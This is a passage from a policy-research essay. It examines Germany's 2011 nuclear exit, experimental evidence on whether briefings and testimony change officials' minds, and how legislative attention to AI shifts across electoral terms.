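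Merkel gave her full account to the Bundestag on 9 June, in a speech published as *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (Merkel, 2011). She said she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power before Fukushima because she was convinced that, as far as anyone could judge, it would not materialise in a high-technology country with high standards, and now it had. She conceded that Germany would never face the same earthquake and tsunami, but she now doubted the reliability of the probability estimates on which politicians base their decisions. For the same reason, she wanted the grid regulator to be able to hold one closed reactor in reserve until 2013 in case of a blackout, however unlikely one seemed.

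The Safety Commission's figures weaken this argument. Fukushima's builders had not protected it against a tsunami of a size that, on the published evidence, occurs about once in 1,000 years. German designs allowed for earthquakes expected once in 10,000 years and floods expected once in 100,000. Fukushima therefore looks more like a failure to prepare for a foreseeable flood than a remote possibility coming true. Merkel's defenders can answer that Japanese regulators had also considered the plant safe, and that German experts might have overlooked something too. That is a fair reason to trust safety estimates less, but it doesn't justify singling out reactors opened before 1981 or choosing 2022 as the phase-out deadline.

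### The charge of opportunism

Three days before the Baden-Württemberg election, the Süddeutsche Zeitung published minutes of a meeting between the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, and leading industrialists on the day of the moratorium. According to the minutes, he said that the coming state elections had put politicians under pressure and that decisions were therefore not always rational. Brüderle told parliament that the minutes were wrong, and the head of the industry federation backed him, according to DW's *Energy vs. Elections* (2011). A member of the federation's executive committee then told the same newspaper that Brüderle had used those phrases, The Local reported. On 16 March, *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (Zawilska-Florczuk, 2011) had already called the moratorium mainly a "PR trick".

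Merkel made the closures permanent when she could have let the moratorium expire in June. This is evidence against the charge that she acted only to get through the state election on 27 March. It is weaker evidence against the broader charge that her motives were electoral, because the pressure continued after that vote. Bremen voted in May and Berlin in September, a federal election was due in 2013, and the Greens had just shown that they could take a conservative stronghold. Giving up nuclear power removed the Greens' best issue and an obstacle to governing with them.

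The election probably explains why Merkel acted within days and closed the oldest plants before anyone had inspected them. Her view of nuclear power may also have changed. Her own explanation is coherent, but she gave it only after the policy had changed, so it cannot establish whether her view or the policy changed first.

### Britain and France

Every European country with reactors saw the Fukushima accident, and European Union leaders ordered safety assessments of all EU reactors. Neither the British nor the French government decided to leave nuclear power. Most British reactors were gas-cooled, unlike Fukushima's, but French reactors were water-cooled, as all German ones were.

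| | Germany | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the accident | Exit agreed in 2000, delayed in 2010 | Build new reactors | Keep the fleet, with one more reactor under construction |
| Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | 22% | About 16% | About 75% |
| Greens in the lower house | 68 of 620 | 1 of 650 | A few of 577 |
| Public opinion | Mostly opposed before the accident | More people favourable than unfavourable | Mostly for a gradual exit by June 2011 |
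| Nearby elections | State elections in March | Local and devolved elections in May | Local elections in March, presidential in 2012 |

Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, published his interim findings on 18 May, one day after the German safety report. He too found his country's plants sound and saw no need to curtail operations. Five weeks later, the British government confirmed eight possible sites for new reactors. The two governments received similar technical advice but did opposite things, which is further evidence that the advice did not determine what they did. France's regulator demanded expensive improvements but no immediate closures.

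Neither a nearby election nor hostile public opinion is enough to cause an exit from nuclear power. France kept nuclear power even though it held the second round of its local elections on the same day that Baden-Württemberg voted. In an Ifop poll that June, about three-quarters of French respondents wanted to leave nuclear power, most of them over 25 to 30 years. France's heavy dependence on its reactors made leaving harder, but Britain depended on nuclear power less than Germany did and also kept it.

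Only Germany had both an exit plan and a strong Green party. The Greens had helped write the plan, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. A plan may not be strictly necessary, since the Swiss government decided in May 2011 not to replace its five reactors, although it let them keep running. But the plan helps explain Germany's speed. As with Kefauver's drug bill, a detailed proposal already existed when the crisis came, and in Germany most of the opposition already supported it. Balsmeyer (2011), in *Stresstester haben niemals Zeit*, called the new policy a return to the old agreement. The end dates were nearly the same, but under the old agreement most of the eight reactors would still have been running that summer.

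### Compensation and second thoughts

The companies sued. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled the temporary shutdown of the Biblis plant unlawful, partly because the state had not given its operator, RWE, a hearing. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit and held that parliament could respond to Fukushima without new evidence of danger in German plants. But it awarded compensation for some of the electricity that companies could no longer produce under their old allowances, and for investments they had made relying on the extension. The government settled with four companies in 2021 for about €2.4 billion.

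Germany kept to the timetable through several changes of government, with only one delay. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, Olaf Scholz's coalition, which included the Greens, kept the last three reactors running past the end of 2022, until 15 April 2023.

Critics object that Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal power and imports had replaced much of the lost output. Supporters point to the rapid growth of renewable energy and the nuclear waste Germany did not produce. The estimate is a serious objection to the order of the closures but a weaker one to leaving nuclear power at all, since the result would be different once wind and solar power had replaced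 the coal. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but the former operators are dismantling the reactors and have shown no interest in restarting them.

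## Do briefings and testimony change officials' minds?

Case histories rarely show what a briefing achieved, because nobody knows what the official would have thought without it. Merkel's two expert commissions reported after she had largely made up her mind, and Matthew Meselson's access to Kissinger in 1969 coincided with similar advice from the president's own scientists. Experiments can show more if researchers choose at random which officials receive some information. The two groups should then be otherwise alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the information. Several teams have run such experiments with real officeholders, although most measured outcomes that are easier to change than laws.

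### Mayors in Brasília

The closest thing to a controlled test of a post-election briefing took place in Brazil in late 2016. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 mayors who had just won election or re-election and were attending a convention in the capital before their terms began in January. The researchers invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on sending residents letters to remind them to pay their taxes. A local instructor summarised trials in which such letters had raised payments, took questions and handed out a short policy brief.

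Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the town halls without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were using reminders, and attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Because mayors who chose to attend might have been keener on tax collection anyway, the researchers compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who did not attend. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are just about compatible with no effect.

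Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by roughly four points on average across all those invited. This smaller figure is the more useful one for planning a briefing campaign, since officials can't be made to attend.

Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was easy to adopt. Reminder letters cost little, bring in money and offend hardly anyone, and a Brazilian mayor has considerable power to act alone. The researchers also concede that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. Their result is good evidence that a single session can change what a government does when there are almost no obstacles.

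In a separate experiment, the same team asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much an early-childhood programme would improve test scores in their own towns, and then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, officials revised their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. Officials gave more weight to larger studies and did not discount results that contradicted their beliefs. All this happened within minutes, so the experiment shows that officials can take in evidence, but not that they will remember it.

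### Confident and unfamiliar

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found more bias. They surveyed 400 people, mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers.

The participants assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes to estimate how much a hypothetical programme, such as school meals, would raise enrolment. They then saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than their own estimate, some with wide margins of error and some with narrow ones, and estimated again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the margins of error. Vivalt and Coville say the two biases together could lead someone to expect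 an effect almost 10% larger than correct reasoning from the same starting point would give, and to be too sure of it.

The policymakers were initially more confident than the researchers, despite being less familiar with the programmes. Their biases were not measurably worse than anyone else's. Senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on summaries from people like these, so a mistake made lower down can reach a minister as settled fact.

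In this experiment, "good news" meant that a programme worked better than expected. Neither the Brazilian nor the World Bank experiments tested a warning that a technology might be catastrophic. If officials also prefer good news about dangers, they will accept reassurance more readily than alarm. That would fit how quickly Congress lost interest in genetic engineering in 1977, though the new evidence and the lobbying can explain that on their own.

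### Evidence against one's own side

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) expected politicians to reject facts that contradicted their attitudes, and expected more evidence to overcome this resistance. They tested both ideas in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, measuring how the politicians interpreted information, not how they voted.

*Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, a popular account by two members of the research team, reported that politicians given more evidence held to their beliefs more firmly. Ordinary people reason this way too, but a later article, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians resist attempts to correct the bias more than the general public does.

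Politicians' prior commitments probably explain the difference between the Danish and Brazilian results better than any general openness or hostility to research. The Brazilian research concerned reminder letters and early-childhood programmes, which few mayors are committed to opposing. The Danish experiments dealt with the performance of public and private services, a question that divides left from right, and a politician who has spent years praising one of them has a reason to misread figures that favour the other.

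Dahlmann and Petersen still think that evidence eventually prevails, because few Danish politicians can deny unambiguous facts for years and remain credible enough to be elected. But the evidence that advanced AI could escape human control is far from unambiguous. An official who prefers to doubt it can find qualified people who agree, so doubting it does little harm to the official's credibility.

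### A click is not a vote

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment that tested messages about AI. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some offices received expert information and others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A comparison group received only background on the think tank.

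Expert information raised engagement by 28% relative to the comparison group, and stories raised it by 34%. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that briefers benefit when the subject is new.

These percentages are relative, so the practical effect depends on how many responded to the plainest email. If 10 offices in 100 had responded, a 28% increase would bring that to about 13. Engagement also took very little effort. The researchers, in an account excerpted by The Living Library, defined it as clicking on the fact sheet or story, clicking to register for a webinar, or attending the webinar.

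A click on the fact sheet shows only a little attention. It may come from an aide whose boss never hears about the subject, or from an opponent who wants to know what the other side is arguing. Even a legislator who reads the fact sheet and believes it still has to decide that AI matters more than schools or roads, choose a remedy, and perhaps defy a party leader or a donor to vote for it. Some legislators will drop out at each step, so a large rise in clicks could produce a very small change in votes, or none.

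The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested briefings inside a legislature in the American South. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, telling each about four bills picked at random. He explained in the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that this design let him see whether the information changed a legislator's position on a bill. As the title suggests, he found that it did. However, he was working for a caucus of legislators at the time, so the legislators he briefed saw him as something close to a colleague.

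### ControlAI's signatures

Campaigners have briefed far more politicians about catastrophic AI risk than researchers have. ControlAI, a small campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful systems, reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians since the previous autumn. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed its campaign. In Canada, other advocates credit one ControlAI employee with assembling a cross-party group of MPs who signed a similar statement, and with prompting hearings on the subject.

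The signatures are real and public, so these politicians were clearly willing to put their names to the concern. It is much less certain that the briefings were the cause. AI products improved quickly and received heavy news coverage between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Some of the signatories would have worried anyway, and some may have signed because a colleague had. Separating these influences would require a comparison with similar parliamentarians whom ControlAI had not approached.

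Comparing politicians who met the campaigners with those who did not would not show whether the briefings changed minds, because politicians choose which meetings to accept. Those already uneasy about AI are more likely to meet a group that shares their worry. Dividing the number of signatures by the number of meetings has the same flaw, and would also count any politicians who signed without a briefing.

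ControlAI also has a stake in the result, since its supporters and donors want to know that briefings work. Its figures can still be accurate, and a public list of names is easy to check, but a stake like this affects which figures a campaign publishes and how it explains them. A campaign has little reason to publicise the politicians who became more sceptical after a briefing.

A campaign could learn much more at almost no cost by copying the Brazilian design. It could randomly choose half of the legislators it hoped to meet, approach them this spring and the others in the autumn, and count both groups' speeches, written questions and signatures in the meantime. The counts would have to include everyone it approached, even those who never replied. Most campaigners cannot meet everybody at once anyway, though they may dislike the delay.

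The same problem affects a wider argument that became popular among AI safety advocates in 2026, which is that a lack of political will now holds back AI policy more than a lack of ideas does. Advocates point out that governments have still not required sensible measures that have already been proposed, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. They also report that many senior officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. They propose many more briefings, repeated by several independent people, because one meeting seldom changes a busy person's priorities.

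The diagnosis is plausible. Officials cannot act on a danger they have never heard described, and an official who first hears of it during a crisis may not know what to ask for. But a lack of political will does not show that briefings create it. Many of the people who make this argument run the organisations that do the briefing, and their impressions come from officials who agreed to see them. Some of them admit that Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic with alarming hacking abilities, may have done more to alert governments to cyber risk than all the campaigners' work. They add that officials worried about hacking but not about other AI risks, which they see as a reason to prepare people before the next shock. It could equally mean that officials respond to harms they can see and that briefings will not persuade them to worry about others.

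### Six hearings in the Senate

Unlike a briefing, testimony is given in public, and a committee chooses the witnesses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings lasted about 15 hours in total and included 21 witnesses.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and at one point counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen". Her own list of witnesses, which has 21 names, gives a more mixed picture:

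| How the list describes them | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry together with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, without industry ties | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Current industry employees were the largest group, but not a majority unless academics with industry ties are included. Even that combined group includes critics of the big companies, such as Gary Marcus and the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell. The people most exposed to AI's present harms, such as victims of automated scams, hardly appeared.

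Leach read the transcripts for recurring ideas and found three that industry witnesses and senators shared. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. The second idea was that nobody can stop AI's development. Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", although two of the experts who had called for one, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. The third was that American companies must stay ahead so that AI reflects American values rather than Chinese ones.

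Leach argues that these ideas spread from the industry to the senators and made strong regulation look impossible or unpatriotic. Altman's lost caveat illustrates how that might happen. But Leach's method cannot show that it did, because she has no record of what each senator believed beforehand. Senators also invite the witnesses, and may pick people they expect to agree with them.

The order of events also sometimes weakens her argument. She quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker had used it two hearings before Dally did. Senator Chris Coons was already worrying about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing. Both senators could have picked up these ideas from the industry outside the hearings, or from newspapers. Counting witnesses and statements over several years would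 show whether the balance changed, but not who had persuaded whom.

Leach, a critic of the industry, focuses mainly on ideas that discourage regulation. Speakers at the same hearings also expressed a good deal of alarm. Altman said he feared causing significant harm to the world, and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. In 2025, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican during the hearings, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems for testing before release. Testimony may have helped form the two senators' concern, but it is just as possible that they were already worried and arranged the hearings for that reason.

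### When a briefing is likely to matter

A briefing is most likely to change the mind of someone who has not yet taken a side. A survey at Harvard in March 2026 offers weak evidence of this for AI, although the audience was not made up of officials. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who leads an institute that warns of this risk. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

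The survey has the weaknesses of campaign evidence. The audience chose to come, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the study. People may also have given higher answers out of politeness. The contrast between newcomers and experts is still useful because both groups heard the same talk. It is consistent with state legislators' greater interest where AI policy was new.

An election briefly increases the number of uncommitted officials, and the Brazilian session reached mayors at that point. The chance to persuade officials shrinks once parties take positions. A legislator who has campaigned for or against AI regulation is more like a Danish politician reading about private services, and sending that legislator a longer report may be counterproductive.

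The official also needs an easy way to act on a briefing. The Brazilian mayors could order a letter. Reagan could ask his generals a question after watching *WarGames*, and Laird could request a review of germ weapons. A new member of Congress can question a witness, sign a letter or support a colleague's bill within weeks of a good briefing. These steps are mostly signs of attention and stated concern, which helps explain why both can grow quickly while the law stays the same, since a statute also needs votes from legislators who have heard different briefings.

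Officials' responses also depend on who briefs them. The Brazilian session carried the names of the mayors' own association, Columbia and Harvard. In experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or a professional lobbyist. Roy Curtiss's earlier caution gave him a similar advantage in the gene-splicing debate of 1977. AI campaigners and AI companies both lack that advantage, because legislators know in advance what each will ask for. Either would probably do better to persuade a committee's own staff than to request another half-hour with its chair.

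## Does attention rise or fall over an electoral term?

Briefings work best on officials who have not yet taken a side, so it matters how long newly elected officials stay interested. Political scientists have found reasons for attention to fade over an electoral term, reasons for it to grow, and evidence that the electoral calendar hardly affects it. Most of their work concerns presidents, budgets or lawmaking in general. The figures on AI are newer and cover few complete terms.

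### Why attention might fade

The best-known argument for a decline is in *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972). Anthony Downs, an economist, thought that most domestic problems suddenly become prominent, stay so briefly and then fade from attention while still largely unsolved. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first only experts worry about the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. In the third stage people realise how much a solution would cost, in the fourth they gradually lose interest, and in the last the problem gets only occasional notice.

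Downs was describing the public, and the stages of his cycle have no set length and no link to elections, though the sudden rise and fall of Congress's interest in gene splicing in the 1970s appears to fit the pattern well. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested the theory on American data, found that the government's organisational activity peaked either with public concern or just after it, so officials may be busiest with a subject when voters have started to forget it.

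The political scientist Paul Light offered a reason for decline that does depend on how far into the term a president is. In *The President's Agenda* (1982), he described a cycle of decreasing influence. A president arrives with goodwill in Congress and high public approval, and each fight uses some of it up, so proposals sent early have the best chance. In 2007, Beckmann and Godfrey likewise found that new presidents get more of the policy they want during an early "honeymoon".

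Dominguez (2002), in *The President's Honeymoon with Congress*, calculated how often the president's side won House and Senate votes on which the president had stated a position, excluding votes to confirm appointees. Across the first years of six presidents, from Kennedy to Clinton, the average fell from 86% in the first hundred days to 79% in the second and 70% in the third. Presidents took positions on a larger share of votes at the start, so their early success was not simply a result of choosing votes they were more likely to win. The size of their election victories made no clear difference. Kennedy won 95% of these votes in his first hundred days and Nixon won 100%, though each had been elected with barely half of the two-party vote.

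The honeymoon appeared mainly when the other party controlled the chamber, and George H. W. Bush did not have one in the House. Pacific Standard, which gives slightly different figures from the same research, puts the success rate in later years at only 65%. It also reports that a team led by John Frendreis reached a different conclusion after looking much further back in history.

A success rate also says little about attention, since a president can win most votes in a spring when Congress holds few. Dominguez's other counts come closer to measuring it:

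| Average number of | First 100 days | Second 100 days | Third 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential proposals, first year in office | 82 | 51 | 43 |
| Presidential proposals, other years | 106 | 29 | 20 |
| Recorded votes in Congress, first year | 63 | 149 | 184 |

Presidents make the most proposals in the spring of every year, probably because the budget and the State of the Union address fall then. The difference between first years and later ones was not statistically significant. Congress votes least in the spring, because committees are working on bills. Anyone who compares a new government's first months with the following autumn will therefore find a change even if the election had no effect. A fair comparison would use the same months of other years.

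### Why it might grow

Light described a second cycle that works against the first. Presidents and their staff know least when their influence is greatest, so a new administration may send Congress a weak bill. Administrations become more effective as they learn how to draft a proposal and whom to call. This learning could matter more than usual on a technical subject such as AI, although officials who have learned the subject also leave.

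Studies have found that parliaments pass more laws near the end of a term. Lagona and Padovano found this pattern before elections in Italy, and Brechler and Geršl found a similar one in the Czech Republic. The usual explanation is that voters have short memories, so politicians save popular measures until just before an election. Deadlines would produce the same pattern, because bills take time to prepare and usually lapse when a parliament dissolves, so their sponsors hurry to finish them.

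Attention can peak early in an electoral term even if the number of laws passed rises late in it. Kefauver's drug law passed in the final weeks before the 1962 midterms, but many of the hearings were held years earlier. A study of post-election honeymoons and a study of end-of-term laws can both be right, because they measure different stages of the same process.

The end-of-term findings also cover all laws together, including routine ones that nobody opposes, so they do not contradict Leicht's forecast of deadlock on AI from late 2027. A government can pass dozens of uncontroversial bills before an election while putting off a bill that divides its supporters.

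### Why the calendar might hardly matter

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones doubt that attention follows any regular cycle. Officials can think seriously about only a few subjects at a time, so they neglect most problems for years. When pressure becomes too great to ignore, they overreact. Policy therefore stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes abruptly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner support this with data on government budgets, in which tiny changes and enormous ones are both far more common than a bell curve would predict.

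On this account, an election can start a burst, but so can a disaster or a news story, and most elections will not start one for any given subject. Germany's nuclear policy fits fairly well, because the Fukushima accident led to a change in the law much faster than the 2009 election had.

Peter Mortensen, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2011 study of about fifty years of annual government speeches in Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. Elections and changes of ruling party had little effect on which subjects the speeches covered, except to a limited extent in Britain. Changes in the problems themselves mattered more, since ministers of any party have to talk about a problem like unemployment when it gets worse.

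Some evidence suggests that AI follows a similar pattern. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Party families differed only modestly in how often they mentioned AI, but a great deal in what they said about its effects on work. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view presented AI as a threat to workers, compared with about a third of those from the mainstream and radical right.

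Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to want to support its adoption, after allowing for party family, country and year. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office causes this. If it does, a change of government could lower stated concern about AI without reducing attention to it, because the winners would sound less worried than they did in opposition.

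### What members of Congress do after a surprising election

After some elections, politicians and journalists agree that voters have demanded a change of direction. Scholars mostly doubt that voters send such messages, since each voter has only one vote to express views on dozens of subjects. But legislators who believe there is a mandate may act on it anyway. In 1981, Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, said that Reagan had no mandate but that Congress thought he did and was reacting accordingly.

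Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005), in *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, found a way to measure the reaction. They used the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives members of Congress, and proceeded in three steps:

1. For each vote, they compared the average score of the members voting yes with that of the members voting no. If the two averages were less than 30 points apart, they treated the vote as non-ideological and left it out.
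2. For each member, they calculated the share of the remaining votes in the first year of the Congress that were liberal. This was the member's normal voting.
3. After every ten votes, they compared the member's running share so far with that normal figure. A member more than one standard deviation away from it, in the direction of the party that had won the election, counted as reacting to a mandate.

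Suppose a Democrat cast liberal votes 70% of the time in 1981 but only 50% of the time in the first thirty votes that year. If the standard deviation was 15 points, she would count as reacting to Reagan's victory.

By this measure, 257 of the 535 members of Congress reacted after the 1980 election, but only 74 did after Reagan's much larger victory in 1984. Grossback and colleagues attribute the difference to surprise, arguing that everyone knew in 1984 that Reagan was popular, so members learned nothing new from his re-election. After the 1994 midterms, when Republicans took both chambers, 162 members reacted. The average over all twenty elections from 1960 to 1998 was 130, and it was higher after midterms (147) than after presidential elections (113).

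The researchers then asked what predicted a large reaction. The political scientist Patricia Conley had argued that Congress gives way to a president who is popular enough to claim a mandate. The results better supported the idea that members interpret the election for themselves. About 19 more members reacted when their chamber changed party, and about 36 more reacted when the winning party gained about 45 more seats. Members whose own margin of victory had shrunk were also more likely to react. The estimates of how many more members reacted are rough because they use nine explanatory factors and only twenty elections. The model for individual members is more convincing because it uses 9,432 observations.

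Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2006) give an example from Florida in *Members of Congress Respond*. Claude Pepper and Dante Fascell were Democrats from neighbouring districts, and Reagan had won 55% of the vote in both. They had voted together 92% of the time in 1980. On 7 May 1981, six months after the election, they voted differently on the budget that set out Reagan's programme of spending and tax cuts.

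An earlier paper, *Congressional Response to Mandate Elections* (Peterson, Grossback and colleagues, 2003), examined how long such reactions lasted after the 1964, 1980 and 1994 elections. The team's later work describes bursts of unusual activity that run for some months. The method cannot show a reaction lasting more than a year, because it defines each member's normal voting as the average for the whole first year, and the running share must equal that average by the year's last vote. A member who changed her voting in January and never changed back would show no reaction. The finding that mandates wear off is therefore partly built into the method, but the findings that so many members shifted early, and in the winners' direction, are not.

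The count also misses the effect of replacing members, because a newcomer who votes liberal all year has not departed from her own average. This may be why the count after the Democratic landslide of 1964 was only 78, even though the next Congress passed much major legislation. But landslides are not a reliable sign of a busy Congress. Since the 1860s, they have come before Congresses that passed fewer public laws almost as often as before Congresses that passed more.

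Some commentators saw the November 2026 midterms as a mandate for AI regulation, and Grossback and colleagues would expect the change of control in both chambers to move members. But they measured movement to the left or right in general, which is the biggest limitation for AI. If Republicans moved left on health care in early 2027, we would learn little about their views on AI. A frontier safety bill with sponsors from both parties might also split Congress by less than 30 points, in which case the method would exclude the vote.

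A law can still pass after a mandate ends. History News Network's *The Elusive Mandate for Republicans* notes that Barack Obama won 53% of the vote in 2008 after promising affordable health care, and that Republicans fiercely contested his mandate and gained politically from doing so, but did not stop the legislation. Obama signed it fourteen months after taking office.

### How much legislators talk about AI

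Several organisations now count legislative activity on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, has the longest series of counts for Congress.

| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress (Stanford HAI) | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 | 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 | Witnesses on any AI subject |
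| AI's share of speeches in 33 parliaments (Chueri and Törnberg) | 1.06% in 2023 | 1.70% in January to April 2026 | Speeches matching a broad list of terms for AI, automation and algorithms |
| Federal AI bills (Brookings) | 115 from January 2017 until ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 | 183 between the launch and mid-2024 | Bills relevant to governing or using AI |
| State AI laws (Stanford HAI) | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 | Laws whose text contains "artificial intelligence" |
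| Federal AI regulations (Stanford HAI) | 1 in 2016 | 58 in 2025 | Agency rules and executive orders, including those that remove restrictions |

All five rose steeply, but none counts catastrophic risk separately. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses by subject, and the largest groups between 2017 and 2025 were general AI governance, with 113 witnesses, and national security and defence, with 74. A scientist warning about loss of control would probably fall under general governance, along with many witnesses who discussed other subjects.

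The witness series has increased twentyfold since 2017, but it fell by 22% between 2023 and 2025, which summaries often omit. Both 2023 and 2025 were the first year of a Congress, so the fall does not come from comparing an early year with a late one. For the same reason, it does not show whether attention faded within either Congress.

Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10% and that of universities from 26% to 15%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although a mixed category that includes civil society and non-profit organisations was slightly larger, at 38%. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, industry supplied 27% of witnesses. Industry alone supplied 38% at the six Senate hearings from that Congress that Leach studied, which is a higher share than was typical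 if the two classifications are comparable.

Roughly three-fifths of the growth in the speech series came from talk about AI and work. The share of AI speeches connected to work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in early 2026. Multiplying this by AI's share of all speeches shows that talk about AI and work tripled, from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%. Talk about every other aspect of AI, including safety, rose from about 0.87% to 1.13%.

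Many of those speakers were not worried. A legislature can double its attention to AI because its members want more AI adoption. When speeches about AI and work proposed a response, 55.2% of the mentions were of investment or other help for adoption, and 21.8% were of regulation or restriction.

The number of AI bills changed most abruptly, rising from fewer than two a month before ChatGPT to about nine a month afterwards, as calculated from Brookings' figures. The count depends heavily on how an AI bill is defined. The Brennan Center's tracker lists just over 150 for the whole Congress of 2023 and 2024, fewer than Brookings had counted before that Congress ended. Bill counts also probably exaggerate interest at the start of a term, because introducing a bill takes little effort and sponsors often reintroduce old ones when a new Congress begins.

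The last two series measure rules that officials have already adopted, so they reflect binding action more than attention. A rise in them is not evidence of concern, because the federal total for 2025 includes an order that replaced the Biden administration's safety policy with one meant to remove barriers to AI development.

### How growth can hide a decline

Legislators would probably mention AI more each year even without elections, because it keeps becoming more capable and more widely used. That growth can hide a loss of interest within a term. Suppose a parliament has a four-year term, and ordinary growth alone would increase its speeches on AI by 50% a year, starting from 100. Suppose too that new members are unusually keen at first and later lose interest, so that the actual number of speeches is 30% above the trend in the first year and 30% below it in the last.

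| Year of term | Speeches expected from growth | Departure from trend | Speeches counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +30% | 130 |
| 2 | 150 | +10% | 165 |
| 3 | 225 | −10% | 203 |
| 4 | 338 | −30% | 236 |

Attention rose every year and ended 82% higher by the measure in the last column, but it fell every year relative to the technology's importance. Which measure is more useful depends on the question. A campaigner who needs enough speeches to keep the subject under discussion can be satisfied with 236. Someone asking whether the election created a temporary opportunity needs the third column.

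An analyst would have only the four counts, not the second column, and would try to estimate the trend from them. The counts lie within 3% of a smooth line growing at 22% a year, so the decline would look like slower growth. The decline would become visible only after the next election. If the pattern repeated, the fifth year would bring 658 speeches, nearly three times as many as the fourth, and people would be tempted to attribute the whole increase to the voters' choice.

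The number of witnesses in Congress rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. A new Congress convened at the start of 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT is the more likely cause of most of the increase, because no earlier new Congress had brought a comparable increase, but the two effects cannot be separated using a single series.

### Sorting the speeches by year of term

None of the studies described above tests whether attention to a technology changes with the year of an electoral term. Stanford HAI reports its results by calendar year, as do Chueri and Törnberg, and the research on honeymoons, mandates and end-of-term laws does not single out technology. For now, any claim that officials' interest in AI peaks soon after an election, or just before one, is an inference from research on other subjects.

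The parliamentary speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied could be used to test this directly, because countries hold elections at different times. Britain voted in July 2024 and Germany in February 2025, so in spring 2025 British members were in the first year of their term, German members had just begun theirs, and other countries were close to an election. Growth in AI affected all these countries at once, so an analyst could subtract each month's average across countries, along with each country's usual level, and see whether the remaining attention to AI rose or fell with time since the last election.

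Finding the speeches about catastrophic risk would be harder, but probably feasible. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to identify speeches about AI and work, and its labels matched a human coder's on 97.8% of 538 test speeches. The match rate would probably be lower for catastrophic risk, because it is a rarer subject with vaguer boundaries.

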